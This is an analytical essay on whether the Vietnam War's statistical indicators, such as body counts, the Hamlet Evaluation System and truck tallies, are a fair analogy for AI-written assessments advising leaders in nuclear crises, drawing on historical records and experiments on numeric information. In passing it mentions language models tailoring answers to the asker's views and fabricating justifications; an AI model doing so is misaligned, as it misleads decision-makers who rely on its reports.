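# Where the Vietnam metrics analogy breaks down for AI-generated crisis assessments

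## The comparison with Vietnam and the two questions it raises

During the Vietnam War, the United States government judged its progress largely by statistics. Army units reported how many enemy soldiers they had killed, American advisers graded the security of villages, and the Air Force tallied the trucks it had destroyed. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, became closely associated with this practice. In the usual telling, he trusted the figures and discounted the people who warned that the war was going badly. Critics of military artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the episode to warn that leaders may defer to a machine's judgement as McNamara's Pentagon deferred to body counts. That mistake would be most dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

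An AI system that advises a head of government, though, writes paragraphs within seconds and can answer questions about them, rather than supplying a body count. Such advice raises two questions. Will leaders give it more influence than its accuracy deserves, and will it drive out officials whose disagreement rests on experience and judgement?

### Who draws the comparison

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, compares the scoring of AI-drafted battle plans to the body counts that misled the Pentagon in Vietnam. The plans come from COA-GPT, an experimental program at the US Army Research Laboratory that uses a language model. A simulation awards each plan 10 points for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain, subtracts 10 when friendly units fall or retreat, and reports the casualties on each side. Gallitelli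 objects that a plan can score best by killing the most enemies even if it misses a better manoeuvre, such as an encirclement that avoids needless fighting, or does damage that the score leaves out.

That part of the argument concerns a number, COA-GPT's enemy-casualty figure, which is a simulated body count. Gallitelli also worries that language models' reasoning is hidden and that they state errors in an authoritative tone. These worries have no obvious counterpart in Vietnam, and they matter more when the model's output is a written judgement.

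Pimentel (2025), an engineer and essayist, discusses Vietnam at greater length and writes that McNamara "mistook legibility for understanding." The data showed which roads the army had cleared and which villages it controlled, but not whom the Vietnamese were loyal to. Pimentel sees the same error in Iraq and Afghanistan, where databases and pattern-finding algorithms brought tactical victories but did not address the causes of the insurgencies. The essay does not consider machines that give advice. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein makes a similar complaint about the 2026 war against Iran, in which he thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

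Not everyone draws this lesson from Vietnam. In *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, DeWees (2018), then an Air Force captain and a doctoral student at Harvard, blamed human judgment. DeWees argued that officers who try to say what effect an action had on the enemy tend to answer an easier question, such as what effect they or their superiors would like. A program that measures fear in enemy voices would not change its readings to give commanders good news. On this view, AI could correct the problem that led to inflated body counts. But DeWees was describing narrow programs that each measure one thing, and warned that biased training data would bias even those. The argument applies poorly to language models, which can fit an answer to the views of the person asking.

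The error has a name, the McNamara fallacy, which comes from a 1971 speech about marketing. Daniel Yankelovich, an American researcher of public opinion, described it in four steps, which Today in Science History reproduces from the trade magazine *Sales Management*:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich thought this fine as far as it goes.
2. Disregard what resists measurement, or give it an arbitrary number, which is artificial and misleading.
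3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not important. "This is blindness."
4. Say that what is hard to measure does not exist. "This is suicide."

The fallacy lies in how people treat what the numbers omit, not in using numbers. In early 1962 the Air Force general Edward Lansdale reportedly told McNamara that a list of measures for the war lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it because nobody could measure it.

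### Two reports on one crisis

The Vietnam indicators were the numerical measures of progress that the US government used in the war, chiefly body counts, hamlet security scores and counts of trucks destroyed. The hamlet scores came from the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), a computerised monthly survey that began in 1967. Each indicator reduced a great deal of fighting and politics to a figure that officials could add up across provinces and compare from month to month. If two nuclear-armed states had spent six days in a standoff over a blockaded island, a report in the style of the Vietnam indicators might read, "Day 6. Hostile sorties 212, down 18%. Launchers located 31 of 44. Coastal districts secure 71%, up 3 points."

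An AI crisis assessment is a language model's judgement, written for leaders and their advisers during a crisis, of an adversary's intentions, the risk of escalation or the available options. The model is one kind of decision-support system, which is software that informs or advises the person making a decision. On the same invented day, its assessment might read: "Sorties have fallen, but the crews are probably resting before an operation, and three launcher brigades left their garrisons overnight. There is a 67% chance of an attack within 72 hours if the blockade holds. Easing the blockade would lower that risk, though the adversary's leaders may take it for weakness."

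The second report seems to avoid the McNamara fallacy because it discusses motives and perceptions, but the 67% figure may still be an example of it. If nobody has checked how often such forecasts come true, the figure is an arbitrary number assigned to something that is hard to measure, which is Yankelovich's second step.

It is uncertain how close such reports are to a real nuclear decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, expected AI to influence decisions indirectly, through intelligence and planning work whose readers might not know that a model had shaped it.

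### Five differences

Unlike the Vietnam indicators, the AI crisis assessment is fluent, verbal, opaque, fast and responsive to questioning. Each of these properties could make the assessment more influential and discourage dissent, or make it less influential and encourage dissent.

Fluent prose may make an error more believable than a bare figure would, though readers who have seen well-written mistakes may learn to trust fluency less. Gallitelli supports this concern with a test by Andrea Capaccioni, in which eight of ten references supplied by ChatGPT 3.5 were wrong, as were six of ten from Bard. Those models are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a wrong answer can sound just like a right one whatever the error rate.

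Because the assessment is written in prose, it can cover pride, morale and domestic politics. It could therefore bring Lansdale's x-factor back to the leader's attention, but it could also replace advisers like Lansdale. An official who distrusted the body count could always object that it ignored politics, an objection that is much weaker against a report that includes a paragraph on politics.

A reader who cannot trace how a model reached its answer cannot find the step that went wrong, and may trust the model blindly or refuse to use it at all. Gallitelli, drawing on Army Research Laboratory work from 2014, expects both reactions. The body count was crude, but any officer could understand how a unit was supposed to arrive at it.

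COA-GPT drafts plans in seconds, while a staff takes hours or days. An AI assessment that arrives so early may fix a leader's first impression before any human analyst has reported, or it may free those hours for people to debate. The kind of crisis also matters. Shanahan notes that a leader deciding whether to launch on warning of an attack may have minutes, while other crises allow days or weeks.

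An aide can ask a language model why it gives 67% and what would change the figure, which was not possible with a hamlet score. The model's answers may expose a weak argument or make it seem stronger than it is. According to *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), language models can mislead users by fabricating justifications.

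Gallitelli retells an apocryphal story in which Pentagon officials in 1967 fed everything they could count into a basement computer and asked it when they would win in Vietnam. They came back after the weekend to a card that read "You won in 1965." The joke is about numbers, but it fits the analogy awkwardly because the computer answers a question in a sentence, which makes it closer to an AI crisis assessment than anything McNamara actually had.

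### Unearned authority

Authority here means influence on a decision. It is unearned when it is greater than the source's accuracy on that kind of question justifies. Some arithmetic makes this precise. Suppose a leader begins with a probability *p*, receives advice *a*, and moves to

new estimate = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wa*

The weight *w* is the distance the leader's estimate moved, divided by the distance between *p* and *a*. It is 0 if the leader ignores the advice and 1 if the leader adopts it outright. Authority is unearned when *w* exceeds the weight that accuracy warrants.

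To find the warranted weight, assume that both estimates are unbiased, so that neither leans high or low on average, and independent, so that one party's error tells nothing about the other's. Let *L* be the variance of the leader's errors (their average squared size) and *A* the variance of the adviser's. The blended estimate then has an error variance of (1 − *w*)²*L* + *w*²*A*, which is smallest when

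*w* = *L* / (*L* + *A*)

The warranted weight on the adviser's assessment is the leader's error variance divided by the sum of the leader's and adviser's error variances. The less reliable the leader is compared with the adviser, the further the leader's assessment should move toward the adviser's.

In the invented crisis, suppose the leader puts the chance of attack at 10% and the AI puts it at 67%. If their errors are equally large, *w* should be 0.5 and the new estimate 38.5%. If the AI's typical error is twice the leader's, its variance is four times as great, so *w* should be 0.2 and the new estimate 21.4%. If the leader instead settles on 50% after reading the assessment, *w* is 0.70, which would be justified only if the AI's typical error were about two-thirds of the leader's.

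The assumption of independence often fails. The leader and the model may both rely on the same intercepted messages and satellite pictures, so one bad source would mislead both. When their errors are correlated, less reliable advice deserves less weight than the simple formula gives. If the AI's typical error is twice the leader's and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the warranted weight falls from 0.2 to zero, and the leader should stay at 10%. Shanahan's point about hidden influence adds a further problem, because the leader's 10% may rest on a briefing that a model helped to write. A second assessment from the model would then count some of the evidence twice.

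The formula is also hard to apply in practice. The world has had few nuclear crises, so nobody has a record of errors from which to calculate *L* and *A*, and any figures must come from other kinds of question. An assessment that says only "attack is likely" gives no value for *a* until somebody converts the phrase into a number. The formula is still useful for defining too much deference, as well as the opposite mistake of giving good advice too little weight. DeWees expected the second mistake from experienced officers, whose value to the organisation rests partly on their ability to read a situation.

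Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. It is one cause of unearned authority, and Shanahan expects it to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short, the facts are ambiguous and stress is extreme. A leader with no bias towards machines may still give an assessment too much weight because it is well written, or because nobody has told the leader how often earlier assessments were wrong.

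### Crowding out

Qualitative dissent is disagreement based on judgement, context or experience and not expressed as a measurement. Crowding out is the loss of such dissent, without anyone forbidding it, because it gets less attention, has less standing or has fewer people to voice it. According to Pimentel, the Johnson administration dismissed Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international politics, for criticising McNamara's reliance on metrics. Crowding out is less visible than this kind of punishment, and a government can do it without meaning to.

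Suppose an ambassador who spent years in the adversary's capital thinks the launcher movements are a bluff. AI could keep that judgment from influencing the leader in three ways. The first is a loss of attention, in which the leader has twenty minutes, spends them reading and questioning the AI assessment, and never opens the ambassador's cable. The second is a loss of standing, in which the leader hears the ambassador but gives a hunch little weight beside a forecast that comes with a percentage and an answer to every question. The third is a loss of staff, in which no cable is written because the government has stopped paying people to know that capital well. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used AI to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Targeting is not political analysis, but a finance ministry could easily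 conclude that AI allows similar staff cuts in both.

These losses can happen even when the AI's authority is fully earned. An accurate assessment can still use up the leader's twenty minutes. Losing experts also changes how much weight the AI warrants. If the leader's typical error doubles because the experts have gone, an AI that was half as reliable as the leader is now equally reliable, and its warranted weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 even though the AI has not improved. The measure of unearned authority would then show nothing wrong, which is a good reason to ask about dissent separately.

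### Two ways for the comparison to fail

The comparison with Vietnam can fail in two ways. First, it can get the history wrong. McNamara may have trusted the body count less than is commonly believed, or officials who doubted the figures may still have been listened to. Vietnam would then not be a precedent for the warning about AI advice, though the advice might still be dangerous. Second, AI advice may work differently from the Vietnam metrics. Even if the Pentagon behaved exactly as the critics say, a system that answers questions fluently may affect leaders in ways that a column of figures never did.

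Historians can check the account of Vietnam against archives and memoirs, but checking the account of AI requires experiments on people, tests of the models and simulated crises. The analogy could also fail by understating the danger, as it would if questioning an AI made leaders surer of a wrong answer.

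## What the historical record shows about the Vietnam indicators

In July 1944, when the Allied advance from Normandy slowed to a crawl, commanders measured their progress in hedgerows. In South Vietnam, the insurgents, whom Americans called the Viet Cong, had no front line and lived among the villagers, so holding ground was a poor measure of progress. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis 2009), a history of how the US Army tried to measure its progress in Vietnam, argues that officers tracked many indicators, contrary to the common belief that they only counted bodies. An article in War on the Rocks describes the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) as one of dozens of systems that gathered figures on enemy activity, allied troops and public opinion, producing a deluge of data that nobody knew how to interpret.

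### How a hamlet got its grade

In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a way to measure pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control and win over its people. According to *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017), the agency received the order on a Monday, and McNamara approved its design for the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) that Friday.

American district advisers, who worked alongside the South Vietnamese official in charge of each district, filled in the survey. They graded each hamlet every month. A hamlet could have 50 people or 20,000, and some advisers covered more than 50 hamlets. The first form had 18 questions on security and development, each with up to five possible answers. The historian Moïse explains the grades in *The War in Numbers*. In an A hamlet, the government had all but eliminated the insurgents and was providing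 schools and health care. B and C hamlets were reasonably secure. Insurgents had a significant presence at night in D hamlets, dominated E hamlets at night, and openly controlled hamlets in the last category, VC.

Advisers at the province level reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them. It produced about 90,000 pages a month, including maps that showed the grade of every hamlet. The first report, dated 15 March 1967, described the situation on 31 January. Washington received maps, charts and totals, and a few of the totals that Moïse reproduces give an idea of the picture:

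| Month | Hamlets graded A, B or C | Share of graded hamlets | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 4,700 of 11,830 | 40% | 55% |
| January 1968 | 5,331 of 11,846 | 45% | 62% |
| May 1968 | 4,679 of 11,563 | 40% | 56% |
| January 1969 | 6,851 of 11,347 | 60% | 70% |
| January 1970 | 9,174 of 11,340 | 81% | 90% (includes towns) |

An official could truthfully say that 45% of hamlets were secure in January 1968 or that 62% of hamlet residents were, because the safer hamlets were larger. That month 916 more hamlets had no grade, mostly because nobody had evaluated them, and including them would lower the 45% to 42%. By January 1970 the government had reasonable control of four-fifths of the hamlets, but fewer than 4% had an A grade.

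Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, told reporters in 1967 that officials could "ask the computer questions" about any of some 50 details. They could therefore query HES too, in a limited way. They could get a list of the hamlets that had slipped from C to D, but no explanation, good or bad, for the slip.

Two studies in 1968 showed that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions on the ground. The government then hired a consulting firm to replace the adviser's overall impression with a formula. From July 1969 advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and the computer worked out the grade. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, an economic study of American strategy in the war, reconstruct the calculation:

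1. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group it began with equal odds, 20% each, that the hamlet belonged to one of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).
2. Each answer changed the odds by Bayes's rule. The program multiplied the odds of each class by the chance of getting that answer from a hamlet of that class, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%.
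3. Class A was worth 5 points, B 4, and so on down to 1 for E. The program calculated the average score that the odds implied and rounded it to a whole number.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade.

Suppose an adviser answers no when asked whether insurgents entered the hamlet at night, and that this answer has a 90% chance in an A hamlet, 70% in a B, 50% in a C, 30% in a D and 10% in an E. The odds of the five grades become 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%, which gives a score of 3.8. If that were the only question in the group, the score would round to 4, a B. To combine two groups, the program averaged their rounded scores and rounded down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.5 therefore got an A because both rounded to 5, while one with 4.7 and 4.49 got a B because the second score rounded to 4.

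The chances in step 2 came from a survey of field officers, whose estimates varied widely. The designers dropped the most extreme replies and averaged the rest. Planners saw none of this and received only the final grade for any single hamlet. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores.

The evidence on whether advisers inflated their grades is mixed. An adviser who downgraded four hamlets told a congressional inquiry in 1969 that a "barrage of cables from Saigon" had immediately demanded an explanation. After a couple of weeks spent justifying the change, the adviser concluded that "it may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet." Moïse also thinks that career pressure pushed the grades upward. But *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), which was done for the Army and included visits to 40 district teams, found no sign of inflation.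 Young doubts that the study was independent, since Ithiel de Sola Pool, who led it, had worked on earlier pacification research for the Pentagon. The study could not have settled the question, because it compared advisers' grades with other observers' opinions, and the researchers acknowledged that there was no absolute standard of pacification to check either against. Their fieldwork also dates from 1967, before the inquiry. They also recommended that advisers should not have to justify a changed rating to anybody, which suggests that they saw the danger of pressure on advisers.

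Dell and Querubin point out that Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) grades tended to fall after 1969, which is hard to reconcile with steady inflation. Moïse judges HES more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength, and some soldiers have wanted to bring it back. In *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, Bithorn (2014) argued that commanders in Afghanistan focused too much on counting enemy attacks and needed something like HES to track the population instead.

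### Bodies and trucks

The body count mattered because American strategy relied on attrition, on the theory that an enemy losing soldiers faster than it could replace them would eventually have to give up. After a battle, a unit reported how many enemy dead it had found, and the military command in Saigon added up the reports. For every 100 bodies, the command assumed that another 28 enemy soldiers, later 35, had died of their wounds elsewhere or been permanently disabled.

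Officers who reported low counts hurt their chances of promotion. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam, recalled radio calls after battles in which he did not know the count and the caller replied, "Well, make one up." Eventually an officer would say 250 to end the calls. At the later ratio, that 250 would have added about 338 to the command's estimate of enemy losses. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to fit answers to the views of the person asking, is a rough counterpart, although Schwarzkopf knew that the number was false.

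The body count included some civilians. In 1970 the Army's general counsel looked into whether the count encouraged soldiers to break the rules protecting civilians, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that it did.

Yet the total count of enemy dead may have been roughly right, even though many of the reports behind it were wrong. Artillery and bombing killed many soldiers whose bodies nobody could inspect, disease killed others, and the enemy often carried its dead away. Moïse thinks these uncounted deaths at least balanced the false claims. Even so, the total deserved little trust at the time, because nobody could have known that the errors would cancel out.

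The truck count went wrong in a different way, because the sensors behind it could be fooled. Operation Igloo White was an American programme to stop supplies moving south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle routes through Laos. *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay by Artificial Bureaucracy on the Maven targeting system and its forerunners, describes how it worked. Aircraft and crews scattered some 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the trail. Relay planes passed the signals to IBM computers at a base in Thailand, which predicted where convoys would be, and the Air Force sent strike aircraft there. The sensors could not tell a truck from an ox cart. The North Vietnamese played recordings of engines, drove animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off the chemical detectors.

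The Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged. When daytime flights failed to find the wrecks, its personnel joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater." This discrepancy could have arisen without superiors demanding false reports, because the sensors used to direct the planes also supplied much of the evidence that there had been trucks to hit.

### Whom the numbers deceived

The usual story of misplaced trust in numbers fits the early war best, though McNamara's trust was selective. He had pressed for statistics that showed progress, but when the State Department's intelligence bureau used official statistics in October 1963 to argue that the war was going badly, he was furious and asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk to make sure it did not happen again. Michael Forrestal, a White House aide, had been among the officials most sure that the reports gave pessimists no support. By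 January 1964, according to the CIA's history of its relations with Vietnam policymakers, he was complaining that an "excessively mechanical" statistical system had given Washington a grotesquely inaccurate picture.

McNamara's confidence did not last. In December 1963 he told President Lyndon Johnson privately that the war was going badly, although a week later he told a congressional subcommittee that the United States still hoped to withdraw most of its troops by the end of 1965. At a White House meeting in December 1965, Johnson asked whether it was true that no military action could make victory certain. McNamara agreed, adding, "We have been too optimistic." In 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a private study of the enemy's will to fight, which concluded that planned American measures would probably not break it. That October he told Johnson that there was no reasonable way to end the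 war soon and that pacification had, if anything, gone backward. Studies of Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, deepened his doubts. In April 1967 he asked the CIA for its own regular estimates of enemy strength and of progress in pacification, in effect a civilian second opinion on the military's figures.

McNamara's own statisticians were sceptics too. Alain Enthoven ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, which people now tend to associate with faith in body counts. In May 1967 he reported to McNamara that the enemy had started the shooting in over 90% of company-sized firefights. An enemy that chose when to fight could also control its losses, and Enthoven thought it could hold them to about 2,000 a week however many Americans arrived. This analysis, based on counting firefights, seriously undermined the strategy of attrition. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later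 argued in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis.

Leslie Gelb, who had directed the secret Pentagon history of the war known as the Pentagon Papers, and the political scientist Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that the system for informing presidents had worked. In their account, successive presidents heard realistic and often gloomy forecasts but escalated anyway because they believed that losing South Vietnam to communism would be worse than a costly stalemate. If Gelb and Betts are right, better statistics would not have ended the war much sooner, and the idea that the Pentagon believed its own numbers is mostly a myth.

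I find no good reason to dismiss this, but it explains the large decisions better than the smaller errors.

Johnson received daily figures for American deaths that left out reports still in transit, and Moïse thinks the President probably did not realise how incomplete they were. The public heard more optimism than McNamara felt.

Commanders mostly knew the weaknesses of their measures. According to the article in War on the Rocks, General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces from 1964 to 1968, knew the body count's limits and used other measures too. His successor, General Creighton Abrams, warned in 1968 that under the pressure of targets some people had leaned towards "the better side of things" and that officers had to look past the chart. William Colby, who succeeded Komer, defended HES as a handy tool but said it was not "a precise thermometer". Dell and Querubin report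 Daddis's complaint that officials relied too much on summary statistics without asking what they implied about policy. Young quotes a harsher verdict from the RAND analyst Ben Connable, who describes troops reporting data that often did not exist, for objectives they did not believe in, to analysts whose superiors wanted progress.

A metric can also change how people act even if they do not believe it measures security. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from waters where they were more likely to find insurgents.

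### The 1967 dispute over enemy strength

The best-known dissent over the Vietnam indicators was a dispute over two competing sets of numbers. In January 1966, the military command's list of enemy forces, the order of battle, included 79,600 regular troops, 103,573 irregulars (guerrillas and part-time militia) and 39,175 political workers. The figure for political workers did not change until October 1967. The figure for irregulars rose once, in May 1966, and then also stayed the same. Moïse writes that such numbers did not even deserve to be called guesses.

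Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, noticed that the figures were inconsistent. According to a CIA review of a book about him, anyone who combined the enemy's desertion rate with the body counts had to wonder how such a small force could keep fighting. Captured documents suggested that the Viet Cong were two or three times as numerous as the official charts showed. By December 1966, Adams put total enemy strength at 600,000, about twice the official figure. Other CIA analysts preferred about 500,000.

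Some military officers agreed that the official total was too low. In May 1967 the command's intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the figure for political workers and raise the one for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the President would react, blocked the change. McChristian's successor, General Phillip Davidson, told the staff that headquarters would not accept a figure higher than the one the press already had. At conferences that summer, military analysts presented estimates they thought were too low.

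The CIA gave way in September. The two sides agreed to leave the militia out of the total and to list the political workers separately. The official total fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October, even though the enemy's ranks had not shrunk by 60,000 people.

The command's reasons for omitting the militia were nearly a textbook case of the McNamara fallacy. Its officers argued that the militia was too ill-defined to categorise easily, that they had little solid intelligence on it, and that it mattered little to the war. This argument combines Yankelovich's second and third steps. But it seems to have been partly a pretext. According to George Allen, a CIA analyst on Adams's side, one of the officers who defended the low total admitted years later that he had never believed it.

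The pressure also affected the count of regular troops. On 31 January 1968, when the enemy launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam, the order of battle listed 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in the country. By July the command admitted that the true figure had been 93,501. Moïse thinks an honest count might have led officials to take warnings of an offensive more seriously.

### Silenced, discounted or never collected

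Accounts differ on how Adams was treated. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21* says that a superior told Adams to drop the campaign because enemy strength was the military's business, and that one of Adams's reports went only to a small group that excluded the National Security Council and the command in Saigon. A declassified CIA document says that Adams had extensive opportunities to make the case, including full briefings of the agency's Board of National Estimates and a place on the team that went to Saigon, and that colleagues thought the challenge needed more research. Both accounts could be true. Adams got a hearing inside the CIA and lost the argument, while the command's own analysts had orders not to let their estimates of enemy strength go above a ceiling.

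Neither group was pushed aside by numbers, since both had their own. A better example of crowding out is Paul Kattenburg, a State Department expert on Southeast Asia. At a meeting of senior officials in August 1963, Kattenburg severely criticised the South Vietnamese government and said that Washington did not understand the situation. Kattenburg later recalled that the others ignored the remark or said that it "was not backed by anything." The State Department then gave Kattenburg what the CIA's history calls "Siberia-like assignments", so Kattenburg was punished as well as ignored. Still, one would expect officials who demand figures to object that a country expert's judgement was not backed by anything.

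The CIA's 1966 study of the enemy's will to persist is evidence on the other side. McNamara asked for a judgement on that will and took the answer seriously, even though willpower is about as hard to measure as Lansdale's x-factor. The statistics had not stopped him from considering other kinds of evidence. They may even have prompted the request, because by then he distrusted them.

Some dissent never reached anyone who could discount it. If the adviser who vowed not to downgrade another hamlet kept that vow, the data would show only a grade that stayed too high. Communities entirely under Viet Cong control were sometimes missing from the government's list of hamlets, and so from HES. The monthly survey that asked South Vietnamese villagers what they thought of their government and the war began only in March 1970, three years after HES. Historians can find suppressed memoranda in archives,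 but opinions that nobody wrote down are hard to recover, so the record probably understates how much dissent was lost.

### Defensible numbers, and how outsiders attacked them

The government went on producing the figures even though many officials doubted them. The historian Theodore Porter offered a general explanation for this kind of behaviour in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), which *Artificial Bureaucracy* applies to military targeting. He argued that institutions adopt numerical rules because such rules are easier to defend than judgement, whether or not they are more accurate. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours and developed strict methods for comparing costs and benefits largely because rival agencies and other opponents kept attacking its decisions. Officials under suspicion need a method to point to because they cannot rely on their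 own judgement as trusted officials can. This explanation fits Vietnam well. A general could defend "62% secure" before Congress more easily than a feeling that things were improving, and Kattenburg had no such figure to point to.

The same features that make a number defensible also give opponents something to challenge. The CIA found that the Air Force's truck claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks the CIA believed existed in all of North Vietnam. This shows that an outsider could challenge the system's output by comparing two numbers, although Artificial Bureaucracy says that nobody outside the system had standing to do so. Two other checks also required no access to sensors or visits to hamlets. Adams compared the enemy's losses with its supposed size, and anyone with the monthly order of battle could have noticed that the figure of 39,175 never changed.

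HES could later be checked far more elaborately. The data survived because lawyers subpoenaed the computer tapes in a lawsuit involving IBM. Dell and Querubin found the tables of probabilities in uncatalogued documents at an Army base in Washington and used them with the advisers' original answers to reproduce every rounded score. They could then recover the unrounded scores, which no planner had seen, and identify the hamlets that had just missed a higher grade.

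A hamlet that scored 4.49 was practically as safe as one that scored 4.5, but the two received different grades. The Air Force used the grades, among other things, to plan strikes, and hamlets just below a threshold were more likely to be bombed. Near a threshold, the grade had unearned authority, because it affected decisions while carrying almost no information. Comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold also let researchers estimate the effects of bombing, much as a randomised experiment would. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against an average of 38%. It lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Bombing also worsened the next quarter's grade, which made further bombing more likely.

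These results apply to places that planners bombed because of the grade, not to those where they had good intelligence about a target. Much of the evidence on outcomes comes from HES itself, although opinion surveys and military records show similar patterns. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated grades but nobody distributed them, and the thresholds made no difference, which supports the conclusion that the grades themselves influenced the bombing.

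The opacity of AI crisis assessments is only partly new. An officer reading a B in 1970 had no more idea of the calculation behind it than a minister reading an AI assessment would have. But HES had written rules. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, an online collection of the system's documents, lists a manual for each program, including the one that did the Bayesian scoring. Someone with the manuals, the tables and the answers could work out by hand why a hamlet got a B. A language model's calculations can also be stored and repeated, but this would only reproduce the assessment and would not give critics a rule they could read and dispute.

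Errors in prose are also harder to detect. A claimed total of destroyed trucks can be compared with the number of trucks in North Vietnam, but "The crews are probably resting before an operation" contains no total to check. A single crisis cannot refute the 67% beside it either, because that estimate leaves a 33% chance that no attack comes. Testing it requires many similar forecasts and their outcomes. Even the Vietnam checks were slow. The command took until July 1968 to correct its January troop figure, and Dell and Querubin published their analysis more than four decades after the bombing ended. A leader in a nuclear crisis might have only an afternoon to check an assessment.

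## Experiments on numbers, words and fluent prose

Porter argued that the Vietnam indicators survived because officials under suspicion need a figure to point to. His explanation concerns institutions, but numbers may also sway individual readers. If the body count was influential because it was a number, an AI crisis assessment, which is mostly prose, should have less influence. Experiments have tested both the influence of numbers and the supposed weakness of prose. Most participants were members of the public answering short surveys, though some were military officers.

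### A number beside a word

The best evidence that numbers themselves influence people's choices comes from Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?* They ran 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 people. In a typical experiment, participants chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which respect to show as a number, and showed the other in words, icons or bars.

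In one experiment, 1,000 people imagined choosing between Hotel Luxe, rated 5.0 at $400 a night, and Hotel Milton, rated 3.0 at $100. Half of them saw the ratings in digits and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices in digits and the ratings as rows of stars. The first group chose Luxe 51.6% of the time, and the second group 33.0%. Chang and colleagues call this tendency to give more weight to information shown as a number "quantification fixation".

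One objection is that cash symbols are vaguer than digits, so the two groups did not have quite the same information. Another experiment, with 2,000 people, avoided this problem. Participants decided which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance through the ranks and the other more likely to stay with the company. A key told everybody what the words meant ("Almost certain = 95%"), and two extra groups saw both likelihoods in the same form.

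| Likelihood of advancing | Likelihood of staying | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Words | 44.2% |
| Words | Words | 32.7% |
| Number | Number | 27.9% |
| Words | Number | 21.8% |

The two groups in the middle rows did not differ significantly, so numbers by themselves had little effect. Mixing the two forms distorted the choice. Mixing them also reduced earnings in an experiment where participants hired someone to answer trivia questions and received a bonus for each correct answer. They earned 6% less when the less useful of two test scores was the one in digits.

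Chang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to comparison fluency, which is how easy it feels, and is, to compare options on one piece of information. Subtracting 80% from 95% is easy, but comparing "very good chance" with "almost certain" takes an extra step. Two results support this account. When 2,000 people chose between plans for a new park, scores such as 75/100 and 25/100 shifted choices by 9 points in the expected direction. When the same scores were written as 51/68 and 23/92, choices moved slightly the other way. And in a representative sample of American adults, people who felt comfortable with numbers showed a stronger effect, while skill with numbers made no significant difference.

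The researchers also tested rival explanations. Putting a number on an attribute did not make participants think it mattered more, and a range such as $25 to $45 worked as well as a single price, so the appearance of precision was probably not the cause.

This fits the way senior officials dismissed Kattenburg's judgement of South Vietnam in 1963. It also suggests that a leader would give the AI's 67% more weight than an ambassador's hunch. That is an extrapolation, because participants in these experiments compared the features of two options and never had to choose between two advisers who disagreed. Chang and colleagues also think the effect might disappear or reverse where putting a number on something feels distasteful, as it may when lives are at stake.

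If the problem is mixing numbers with words, one remedy is to put everything in the same form. The ambassador could also give a percentage, which would put the cable on a more equal footing with the AI assessment. But the ambassador's reasons would still be in words, and an official who cannot honestly attach a figure to a doubt might leave the doubt out. The other remedy is to take the percentages out of the AI assessment, which has its own drawback.

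### A probability in digits

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numerical probabilities because they feared the numbers would look more scientific than they are. A 2015 Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum told American analysts that the agency did not condone using percentages to express probability. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested that fear on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at two military colleges, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

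Participants read stories about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some versions gave the chances in words and others in percentages, with 65% for "likely" and 80% for "very likely". Participants then rated on seven-point scales their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

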